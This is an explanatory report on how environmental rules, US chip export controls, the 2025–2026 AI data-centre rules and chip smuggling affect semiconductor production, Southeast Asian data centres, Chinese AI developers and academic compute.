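Taiwan had weaker environmental rules than California and created a national environmental agency only in 1987, the year TSMC was founded. Lighter rules may have lowered TSMC's costs a little, but many countries had weak rules and low wages without developing an advanced chip industry. State money, imported technology and trained engineers set Taiwan apart.

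TSMC took production away from other countries by making only chips that other companies designed, which meant a new chip company no longer needed its own fab. VerWey says this change largely caught American chipmakers, many of which both designed and made chips, "flat-footed". The fabs that made chips for growing companies such as Nvidia were in Taiwan from the start.

### Do environmental rules move industry in general?

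A pollution haven is economists' term for a country whose weak environmental rules attract dirty industries. Their studies usually find that strict rules shift some trade and investment abroad, but not much.

Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed this research in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* and found that environmental regulation does statistically significant harm to trade, jobs, productivity and the number of plants in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects were small compared with general trends in production. In a later presentation, Dechezleprêtre (2020) estimated that stricter environmental policies explain 1–3% of the change in manufacturing jobs, trade and investment over twenty years.

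The OECD's *Foreign direct investment and energy prices* gives a more precise estimate. It covers 3,364 listed manufacturers that already had assets abroad, from 24 countries, between 1995 and 2008. It uses energy prices to measure environmental policy, because carbon taxes and many other climate and air-quality rules make energy more expensive. When energy prices at home rose 1% relative to China's, companies held about 0.5% more assets abroad.

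On average, the companies had 27% of their assets abroad. In the study's simulation, a carbon tax of $55 a tonne that other countries did not match would raise that share by 2.6 percentage points, to nearly 30%. A tax of $15 would raise it by 0.74 points. Companies did not clearly bring assets home when relative energy prices fell, so if a rule drives investment abroad, repealing it may not bring the investment back.

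Other research suggests that simple comparisons miss some of the effect of regulation. If the dirtiest factories in an industry move abroad, those that stay spend less on pollution control, so the industry can look lightly regulated when the rules have had the most effect. In *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, Levinson and Taylor corrected for such problems using data on American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. They estimated that regulation increased the average industry's net imports by an amount equal to about 10% of the growth in trade.

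Heavy, capital-intensive plants tend to respond less to regulation because they are hard to move. Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier found in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005) that pollution costs affected American imports more in industries that could relocate easily. A clothing company can rent another building and move its sewing machines, but a chipmaker would have to leave a building designed around its equipment, stop production and train a new workforce.

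By a rough calculation, if a rule adds 1% to the cost of a $3,000 wafer, a fab that makes 400,000 wafers a year pays an extra $12 million annually. Even if moving the fab to avoid the rule cost only $1 billion, the savings would take over 80 years to cover the move.

The same rule could affect the next fab more, since the company has not yet spent the money. Any relocation would therefore probably be gradual, with old fabs staying open while new ones are built elsewhere. But a company building abroad would still have to make up for lost experience and distant suppliers, and $30 a wafer is small next to the $1,000 gap between Germany and Taiwan.

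### The 2022 halt at 3M's Belgian plant

A rule can also disrupt chipmaking without moving any fabs if it stops production of something they need. This nearly happened in 2022 at a plant in Zwijndrecht, Belgium, owned by the American company 3M. The plant made coolants that keep wafers at the right temperature while machines etch them. These coolants are PFAS, long-lasting fluorinated chemicals that some European governments want to restrict. PFAS pollution had turned up in the soil around the plant and in residents' blood.

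The Flemish authorities tightened the emission limits on 3M's plant and ordered part of it to close in late 2021. The company appealed and lost. Patterson (2022) reports that PFAS production stopped on 8 March and that 3M warned Samsung, SK Hynix, TSMC and Intel.

Resilinc, a supply-chain consultancy, estimated that 3M's plant in Zwijndrecht made 80% of the world's supply of this kind of coolant. Another 3M plant, in the United States, made 10%, and the chemical company Solvay made the other 10% in Italy. 3M did not confirm the figures.

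Chipmakers had enough coolant for one to three months, according to DCD's *Coolant shortage will hit chips and data centers*. Because a fifth of normal production continued, those stocks could have lasted between five weeks and nearly four months. The Flemish government allowed 3M to restart in June, and 3M said restarting would take several weeks. The halt therefore lasted about as long as the largest stocks would have, and much longer than the smallest.

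Despite this, no large chipmaker reported shutting a fab for lack of coolant. Chipmakers bought a record area of silicon wafers in 2022, 3.9% more than in 2021, according to the industry association SEMI. This yearly total rules out a large fall in world output, but not a short local shortage. Star Tribune's *Rare PFAS factory shutdown in Belgium costs 3M* (2022) cites an analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo, who called the effect on daily chip production minimal, and Resilinc, which expected significant effects on some buyers.

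3M increased production at its American plant, though that plant could not meet world demand, and Solvay was the main alternative supplier. There are no public figures for how much each replaced. Fabs also reuse their coolant, so they need new supplies mainly to replace losses and fill new machines. The 80% estimate may also have been too high.

3M installed new pollution controls, agreed to pay €571 million and restarted the plant instead of moving the work to a country with lighter rules. In December 2022, as lawsuits over PFAS mounted in the United States, it announced that it would stop making them worldwide by the end of 2025. The Star Tribune later reported a second halt at Zwijndrecht after a suspected leak.

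The planned exit gave chipmakers three years to test other coolants, whereas the 2022 order had left them with only the stocks they already held. A regulator that wants to end a dangerous process can avoid much of the risk to supply by giving notice. Notice would have been harder to justify in Zwijndrecht, where people were already being exposed. Chipmakers would find it harder to adapt to a wide ban on PFAS, because fabs use these chemicals in several steps and would need many replacements at the same time.

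### Why a fab abroad may not escape US rules

A fab that moves abroad and keeps its American tools stays under US export controls because of the foreign direct product rule, which applies even to goods that never enter the United States. Steinfeld counts eight versions of the rule, most issued since 2018, which cover different products, buyers and destinations.

Whether an advanced AI chip needs a licence from BIS depends, in effect, on how the chip was made, how capable it is and where it is going. If TSMC makes a powerful processor in Taiwan for a customer in China, using American design software and machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research, the sale needs an American licence. Moving the fab to another country would not change that as long as TSMC kept using those tools.

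The rule has worked on TSMC, even though most of its fabs are outside the United States. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers in 2020, when BIS extended the rule to chips for Huawei. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders that May and stopped shipments in September. TSMC later made nearly three million processors for Huawei, which shows that enforcement can fail. But those chips came from a fab in Taiwan that was already subject to the rule, so moving the fab would have made no difference.

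To escape the rule, a chipmaker would have to replace every American machine and program that triggers it. Other countries make substitutes for some of the machines, but in December 2024 BIS extended its controls to many foreign-made chipmaking machines that contain any American parts. It exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls. Leading chipmakers have shown little interest in replacing American tools, since they would risk worse production and lose access to the much larger market outside China. Chinese fabs have a stronger reason to try because they cannot freely buy American tools.

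An international limit on AI chip output would create a stronger incentive to move than export controls do. If some countries closed or restricted their fabs, AI chips would become more valuable, and a country outside the agreement could profit by making them. That country would still need ASML's machines, high-bandwidth memory and several years to build and start a fab. The countries that supply the machines and memory could slow such a move if they had joined the agreement.

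## Do data centres move when chip exports are restricted?

US export controls have led Chinese companies to do some of their AI computing abroad, mostly in rented data centres in Southeast Asia. They moved this work far faster than a chipmaker could move a fab, because renting compute takes little more than a contract and an internet connection. But the controls were only one cause of the region's data-centre boom. In November 2026, the United States extended the controls to large-scale renting.

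A data centre usually takes one to two years to build once it has a power connection, and a company that rents space in an existing centre can start sooner. The operator buys servers ready-made, and they work as well in Malaysia as in China. Distance hardly matters for training an AI model, since it adds a delay of only a fraction of a second to a run that lasts for weeks.

Renting chips abroad was also legal. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its export rules do not cover computing power supplied over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country. Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad, so companies could not move every kind of work this way.

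### Chinese customers and the Southeast Asian boom

Banks have made $48 billion of syndicated loans (shared by several lenders) for Southeast Asian data centres since 2023, according to figures from the bank Natixis in AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). Growth was fastest in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The research firm DC Byte counted about 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity there in 2021 and more than 1,000 in 2024, including sites still under construction or planned.

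Some of the largest operators depend on Chinese customers. DayOne, a Singapore company, obtained about $3.67 billion in October 2026 to expand in Johor. A single customer, which Reuters believes was ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, supplied 69% of DayOne's revenue in the first half of the year, according to 황's *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (2026). Megaspeed, another Singapore company, filled data centres across the region with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

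Data centres would have come to Southeast Asia even without the export controls. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 and resumed only selectively in 2022, so developers turned to nearby Johor, in Malaysia, where land and power were cheaper. Malaysia lets qualifying owners deduct their investment from taxable income, and its power company introduced a faster connection process in 2023. Thailand exempts data centres from corporate income tax for several years. Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which could easily buy Nvidia chips at home, announced investments of billions of dollars in the region between 2022 and 2024. Alibaba had opened data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia by 2018, four years before the broad chip controls.

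Timing cannot separate these causes, because the October 2022 controls and the AI boom began at almost the same time. Figures on who uses the buildings would be more informative, but they are hard to reconcile. Natixis links only $3.6 billion of the $48 billion in loans to projects with Chinese owners and tenants, yet DayOne's October financing alone was larger. The Natixis figure may leave out projects where only the tenant is Chinese, and probably understates the region's reliance on Chinese demand.

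Chip export controls best explain why Chinese companies trained AI models outside China, but so many of the data centres are in Johor because of land, power, taxes and Singapore's restrictions.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first tried to limit the spread of AI data centres with the AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed this requirement for some countries and companies. It measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

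| Group of countries | Main limit on AI chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | almost none for companies based there |
| Most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s |
| China and other countries under a US arms embargo | licences normally refused |

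Large cloud companies could build outside these national caps by becoming approved operators. An approved company from the allied group had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power within the group, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company from the middle group could apply for approval country by country, and approval would have let it buy up to about 320,000 advanced chips over two years. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards a country's cap.

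Critics predicted that the caps would create scarcity in the middle group and give the largest cloud companies an advantage. The figures for a country like Malaysia support that prediction. The allowance of 790 million TPP equals about 50,000 H100s, which need about 70 megawatts including their servers and cooling. That is a small fraction of the capacity developers planned in Johor alone. The same allowance would have covered only about 22,000 of the newer B200s.

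The approval system would have given large companies their advantage. A company with a million H100s, most of them in America, could have placed 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the country's entire ordinary allowance. A local cloud company would have had to get its own approval or compete for part of that allowance. SemiAnalysis referred to both the advantage and the disadvantage in the title of its January 2025 analysis, which included "Microsoft Regulatory Capture" and "Oracle Tears".

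The rule was less likely to cause a shortage worldwide, because it did not limit production. Chips that buyers in Malaysia could not get would have gone to buyers elsewhere. Prices would probably have risen in the capped countries and fallen in the allied ones. The rule's defenders could also point out that it exempted small orders and let governments double their country's cap by signing a security agreement with Washington.

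None of this happened, because the rule never applied in practice. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip prices between January and May are not a fair test of its effects either, since buyers who expected the caps had a reason to order early.

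### Chinese-owned buyers and the May 2026 guidance

From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into its worldwide licensing system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, exporters still need a licence everywhere outside the United States if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The guidance allows genuine data-centre operators to keep using the chips they already had.

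The guidance covered only who received the chips, so a Malaysian-owned company could still buy Nvidia servers and rent them to a Chinese one.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts that business with two licence requirements, one based on the country and the other on the customer.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the data centre has Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these five countries because it sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. 황 reported shortly before the rule was published that the list would also include Norway and South Africa. The final rule omits both but lets the Commerce Secretary add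 countries later.

The customer-based requirement applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or whose owners are. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. A data centre with 760 H100s draws roughly one megawatt, a thousandth of what the largest AI sites use, so the rule covers data centres much smaller than those used for leading training runs.

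Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if a network lets them work as one. The rule also covers chips an operator already owns, if the operator later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. BIS will consider applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses videos for a social media feed, need no licence, which should protect some of ByteDance's ordinary business.

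Strictly, the rule controls shipments and transfers of chips according to how a data centre will use them, though news reports often describe it as treating remote access as an export. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its 2009 position on cloud computing without fully reversing it.

The main dates are close together:

- **19 November 2026:** The rule takes effect.
- **21 December 2026:** The allowance for shipments that were already on their way ends.
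- **19 January 2027:** Public comments are due.
- **17 February 2027:** Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold must have a licence to continue, or face future export restrictions.

### The first effects

Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report in The Straits Times (*Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore*, 2026). Dell and Supermicro told buyers with existing orders about the halt. It was unclear whether the halt would last or Nvidia only needed time to work out how to comply.

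Lenders also became cautious. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on four loans worth $7.8 billion that faced delays, extra reviews or lender withdrawals. Most of that money is a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the investment firm Bain Capital. *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (中财网, 2026) adds that one bank dropped out of a $372 million loan to the operator Digital Halo and a fund withdrew from a $300 million loan in Thailand. DayOne paused its plan to list its shares in the United States. As of late November, there were no reports that any of the four loans had been cancelled.

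A later Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne, describes a similar problem in Indonesia. Zankore, which Nvidia is developing with Nokia and the telecoms company Indosat, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September to buy Nvidia equipment. Its banks now want to know whether it can legally import and use the chips, and it has not drawn any of the money.

The largest estimate of lost business comes from SemiAnalysis, which has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of this business may not be lost, because a delayed contract may only need a licence to go ahead. The total also should not be added to the loans, because a loan and a cloud contract can pay for the same data centre.

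Data-centre borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion between January and 2 December 2026, up 45% from 2025, according to Dealogic figures cited by AsiaOne. But the rule had been in force for only two weeks by then, so almost all of that borrowing came before it. Figures for the first half of 2027 will be a better test of the rule's effect.

### Who loses and who gains

Some companies have gone further than the law requires. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report about neoclouds, which buy AI chips mainly to rent them out. According to the report, sellers of Nvidia chips told neoclouds they would stop supplying those that rented any capacity to Chinese companies, although the rule allows rentals below 12 million TPP. American suppliers were similarly cautious after BIS listed some of their Chinese customers.

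Not all of this caution began with the rule. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported in early November that Nvidia was requiring cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Nvidia was also under political pressure over Megaspeed, which faces scrutiny over possible diversion of chips to China. Some of the disruption might have happened without the rule.

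The country-based licensing requirement may favour large incumbents. In the five countries, Microsoft can import chips without a licence, while an Indonesian or Malaysian cloud company has to apply for one and convince its bank that the application will succeed. Licence approvals could reduce this disadvantage within months. If approvals are slow, American companies will be well placed to take over customers and half-finished sites.

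A company that wants to serve Chinese customers gains little by moving to another country. PaleBlueDot, a Californian neocloud, planned a site in South Korea for the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. South Korea is not one of the five countries, but AsiaOne reports that lenders are asking whether the project needs a licence. A neocloud without Chinese customers has more to gain, since it could avoid the country-based requirement by building in the Philippines instead of Indonesia, at least until BIS adds to the list.

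Capacity that Chinese companies give up can go to others. The head of Liquid Compute said that Asian data centres were "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). Theory predicts that a destination control will lower rents, as happened with the B300, but the evidence is thin so far because B200 rents rose in the same period.

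Chinese companies expect to have less compute. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said training its next AI models would probably take longer, and Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its data-centre plans abroad, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The same article cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If the rule removed all of that compute and China's total would otherwise double every year, the loss would set China back by about seven months.

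### How many restricted chips reached China?

Smuggling differs from renting because the chips themselves enter China, without the required licence. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would need about 0.2 gigawatts of power.

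*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), gives a much higher figure. It estimates that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That would be 700,000 to 1.1 million chips, depending on the model, and Nvidia's latest revenue suggests that it ships that many in about half a quarter. Both estimates can be right, because SemiAnalysis includes later years, when Nvidia sold far more chips.

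SemiAnalysis estimates smuggling by comparing the number of AI chips leaving factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China. Some of the difference could have other explanations, such as chips in storage or data centres the firm has missed. Small errors matter a great deal. If the firm tracked 20 gigawatts of chips and overlooked 5% of those in use outside China, it would overestimate smuggling by a gigawatt. Most of the data are private, so outsiders cannot check how large the error is.

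Public trade statistics provide a partial check. China reports importing Taiwanese servers worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports shipping there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so servers that reach China through another country appear only in the Chinese figures. Most of the gap could be legal trade, since the customs category includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

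Nanos and colleagues use prices to identify the AI servers. Machines arriving in China from Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than an ordinary server and close to the price of one with eight advanced Nvidia chips. They conclude that the trade was worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 for every eight chips, that would be 220,000 chips, needing around 0.4 gigawatts of power.

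The trade figures therefore support only about a quarter of the SemiAnalysis total. The rest could have arrived in earlier years or by routes that the statistics do not show, but that part of the estimate depends on the private data. A high price also does not prove that a server contained restricted chips, because the United States has allowed some AI chips into China. The statistics make large-scale smuggling likely but do not establish how much occurred. They are hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's statement in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion.

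### What leakage means for prices and for the controls

Leakage weakens a destination control's effect on prices elsewhere. In the earlier example, a control shut out buyers of 15 chips in every 100, and the price for everyone else fell by 15%. If a third of those buyers still get chips, the price falls by only 10%. If all of them rent the same number of chips in Malaysia, the price does not fall, because total demand is unchanged.

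This may be partly why it has been so hard to see any effect of the controls on world prices. Before November 2026, the controls kept Chinese companies from buying the best chips but did much less to reduce Chinese demand for them. A rule that stops the renting should lower prices outside China more than the earlier controls did, while raising the premium smugglers can charge in China.

Leakage matters more for the controls' military purpose, because a rented or smuggled chip defeats that purpose as much as a legally sold one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's. If Nvidia ships about 10 gigawatts of chips this year, Huawei's output is equivalent to less than 0.4 gigawatts of Nvidia chips. On SemiAnalysis's estimate, smuggled chips could have given China more compute than a year of Huawei's production.

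Even so, China would probably have bought many more chips without the controls. The burden on law-abiding companies does not show how well the controls work. A strict rule with weak enforcement could delay an Indonesian data centre that has no Chinese customers while smuggled chips continue to reach China.

Restricting rentals could also reduce the United States' influence over Chinese companies' access to chips. When these companies rent chips in data centres abroad, Washington can press the owners to cut them off, but it can't do that if they switch to smuggled chips or Huawei's inside China. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects some Chinese companies to train their models inside China and use foreign data centres mainly to run the finished ones.

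## What do chip restrictions do to AI research?

Chip restrictions make it harder for Chinese companies to train and run large AI models, and have pushed some of them to use each chip more efficiently. Nobody has shown whether Chinese AI research is better or worse overall as a result. Universities and start-ups in other countries are short of chips too, mainly because large companies can pay much more for them.

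### What Chinese developers say about compute

In January 2026 Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that American compute may exceed China's by 10 to 100 times. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he said that American developers put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models, while his team uses most of its compute to serve customers.

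A shortage can hurt research more than products. If a company has 100 chips and needs 80 for customers, losing 10 halves what is left for research. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

Chinese developers also mention constraints other than compute. Yao Shunyu, a researcher at Tencent, told the same conference that Chinese researchers' preference for safe problems might matter more. In a leaked recording of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attributed much of the gap to a lack of high-quality labelled data, which takes time to produce however many chips a company has. He also said that early research on new ideas needs very few chips. The Low Down, which published a translation, notes that Liang has not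 confirmed the recording.

Companies have also rationed their services. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand had outgrown its compute, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). In November, DeepSeek set daily limits for non-paying users and cut off their long conversations, according to *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026).

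The November 2026 rule on remote access could slow the release of new models. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all its overseas compute, people familiar with the matter said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Overseas Nvidia chips were decisive in developing Kimi K3, according to a report cited in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

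Another developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but was already late when the rule took effect. It was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The rule could delay GLM-5.5 further, into 2027.

Start-ups are more exposed than large companies. An analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in their own data centres, while Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals. He also said buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest Chinese chips.

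### How DeepSeek gets more from each chip

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had designed this chip for China with slower links to other chips because the 2022 controls limited link speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how DeepSeek made up for the slow links by reorganising how the chips shared work. This is one of the clearest cases of a chip rule shaping AI research, since the engineers were working around the feature it restricted.

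The company's next major design, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), saves computation partly by using only a small share of its parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, to process each token. The larger version uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or 3%, per token.

The second saving applies to long texts. An ordinary model keeps a record of each earlier token in its working memory and checks all of these records each time it writes a new token. DeepSeek-V4 merges the records of neighbouring tokens. Some of its layers check only the most relevant merged records, while others merge many more tokens into each record and check every record.

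With a text of one million tokens, the larger version uses 27% as much computation per token as the previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for its records. The same computation can therefore produce 3.7 times as many tokens, and the same memory can hold the records of ten times as many conversations of that length. The memory saving is especially useful in China, where high-bandwidth memory is scarce. The savings are smaller for short texts.

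These savings did not end DeepSeek's shortage, since it was cutting off long conversations a few months later. V4 also trailed the best American models, which DeepSeek itself judged to be about three to six months ahead in reasoning.

### Does scarcity make developers more innovative?

Liang thinks American companies are worse at cutting costs because they don't have to. Lin similarly said that developers with few chips have to design their software and hardware to work well together, while those with many have little incentive to. The H800 case supports both claims. But American developers also want cheaper models, and they can't get all the chips they want either.

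Even if scarcity leads to better methods, those methods also help developers with plenty of chips. Suppose an American developer has a million chips and a Chinese one has 100,000. If the Chinese developer doubles the work it gets from each chip, the American developer's advantage falls from tenfold to fivefold. It returns to tenfold once the American developer adopts the same method. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so its lead in efficiency may not last long.

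Distillation may also help explain Chinese developers' low costs. If a company trains its model on answers from one that an American competitor spent billions of dollars developing, its own training bill understates the full cost of the result. Z.AI's delay suggests that these savings matter. The two effects are difficult to separate because developers rarely disclose how much of their training data came from other companies' models.

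DeepSeek is seeking more chips as well as greater efficiency. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the company was raising money partly to expand its computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang told investors Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, and that the company could also get some "noncompliant chips". It also says that staff may spend about half their time on their own research if compute is available.

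### Chinese research before and after the controls

China was already publishing more AI papers than the United States when the 2022 controls began, so a high Chinese total today is not evidence that the controls helped. The South China Morning Post cites counts of over 234,000 Chinese and 172,600 American papers between 2017 and 2022.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of research before and after the controls. It counts papers on methods that save computation or memory, such as compressing models or running them on phones. After the third quarter of 2022, Chinese contributions to these papers rose relative to American contributions.

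The measure is the difference between two counts, so it can rise even if Chinese researchers don't change their priorities. For example, if China makes 200 contributions a quarter and the United States makes 150, the difference is 50. If both counts double, it becomes 100. The data also start in 2022, too late to show whether the Chinese count was already growing faster before the controls.

Jin and colleagues also studied GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in the weeks around four American policy changes (three export controls and the CHIPS Act). After the changes, programmers they classed as Chinese made an extra 0.143 copies per project per week of projects related to language models, compared with an extra 0.012 for those they classed as American.

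This evidence is weak because the researchers inferred each programmer's country from the time of day and counted activity in 18 of every 24 hours as Chinese. If the times are in Coordinated Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, those hours include the European working day and the morning in New York. The week before the October 2022 controls was also a national holiday in China, so part of the increase may have come from people returning to work. Jin and colleagues call their findings associations, not effects of the controls.

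Early on, Science|Business' *US chip embargos threaten Chinese civilian science* predicted that the controls would hurt Chinese AI researchers more than other scientists. The controls may have done less harm than a complete ban would have, because these researchers could still use older chips or rent newer ones abroad.

The controls coincided with other changes. The AI boom drew researchers everywhere into language models. American technology companies also reduced or stopped their AI research in China, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies the country.

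A better study would compare Chinese laboratories that had many Nvidia chips before October 2022 with similar ones that had few. If the controls harmed research, the laboratories with few chips should have fallen behind. But data on who owns which chips is scarce. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10–20% of China's AI computing performance.

### How many chips do universities have?

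No export control restricts American universities' use of AI chips, but their researchers have few. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 and found that the typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. In the same survey, 85% of respondents had no budget for renting cloud compute, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, so it may not represent all academics.

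Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, a fairly small amount for a leading model. On four H800s it would have taken 80 years.

University researchers can share clusters larger than those on their own campuses, but *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describes long waits for them. A typical campus cluster then had a few hundred data-centre GPUs, while companies' clusters had up to tens of thousands. The largest commercial clusters have since grown much larger.

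More compute does not guarantee more influential research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined the GPUs reported in 13,921 conference papers on language processing from 2020 to 2025, and found that GPU capacity added little to an explanation of which papers other researchers cited. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that more computing power was associated with more papers, especially in industry, but that some teams with little compute also wrote highly cited ones. Both studies cover only published research, so they miss projects that researchers never started because they lacked the chips.

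Free models partly make up for the shortage. Lin said his team released a small Qwen model in 2023 after a colleague pointed out that many students could not run experiments on the larger one. Fortune (2026) reports that developers downloaded Google's open models 418 million times from January to mid-August 2026, and that capable, cheap Chinese models are becoming more popular outside China. Four 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold the smaller version of DeepSeek-V4, though not the larger one. If chip restrictions delay new Chinese models, researchers outside China will also have to wait for them.

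### Is regulation to blame for the shortage?

A lack of money explains much more of the shortage at universities than regulation does. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour, 2.8 million hours on H100s would cost about $7.7 million. A rule that raised the price by 2% would add about $150,000, and avoiding that increase would hardly help a laboratory that cannot afford the $7.7 million.

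The survey also predates the US chip tariff and the steep rise in memory prices. Its respondents were short of chips in 2024, when the price of renting an H100 was falling. Export controls that exclude Chinese buyers should, if anything, leave more chips for universities elsewhere.

Large companies can outbid universities because they expect to earn money from the compute. They can also order years ahead, while a university may have to wait for a grant. Start-ups have similar problems. A start-up that rents an H100 at the median advertised price pays 29% more than the average price of actual rentals in October.

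Regulation could affect AI research more in future. The US tariff currently exempts chips for research and start-ups. If the planned broader tariff did not exempt them, and buyers paid all of a 25% charge, a fixed equipment budget would buy 20% fewer chips. In Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, a university that wants an Nvidia server may now have to wait for its supplier to get a licence.

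Most poorer countries had little AI compute before these rules. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Oxford University researchers had found data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries. The AI Diffusion Rule might have widened the gap, but it never applied in practice. There is no good estimate of how much export controls have changed the amount of AI research outside China.

### Can public compute programmes help?

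Governments can buy chips and share them among researchers. Some public systems are far larger than anything a single university owns, but small next to commercial ones:

| Who has the chips | Number of AI chips |
|---|---|
| Typical academic researcher, 2024 | 4 |
| Typical campus cluster, 2024 | a few hundred |
| JUPITER, a European public supercomputer in Germany | about 24,000 |
| IndiaAI Mission, a national programme, late 2025 | about 38,000 |
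| One-gigawatt commercial data centre, if it used H100s | about 700,000 |

The United States began piloting its National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The task force that designed the full programme estimated its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 6% of a one-gigawatt commercial data centre.

Public systems can be useful without matching commercial ones. If JUPITER gave each project 100 chips for a month, it could support almost 2,900 projects a year, each with 25 times as many chips as the typical academic in the survey has. It could not, however, let all those researchers train leading models.

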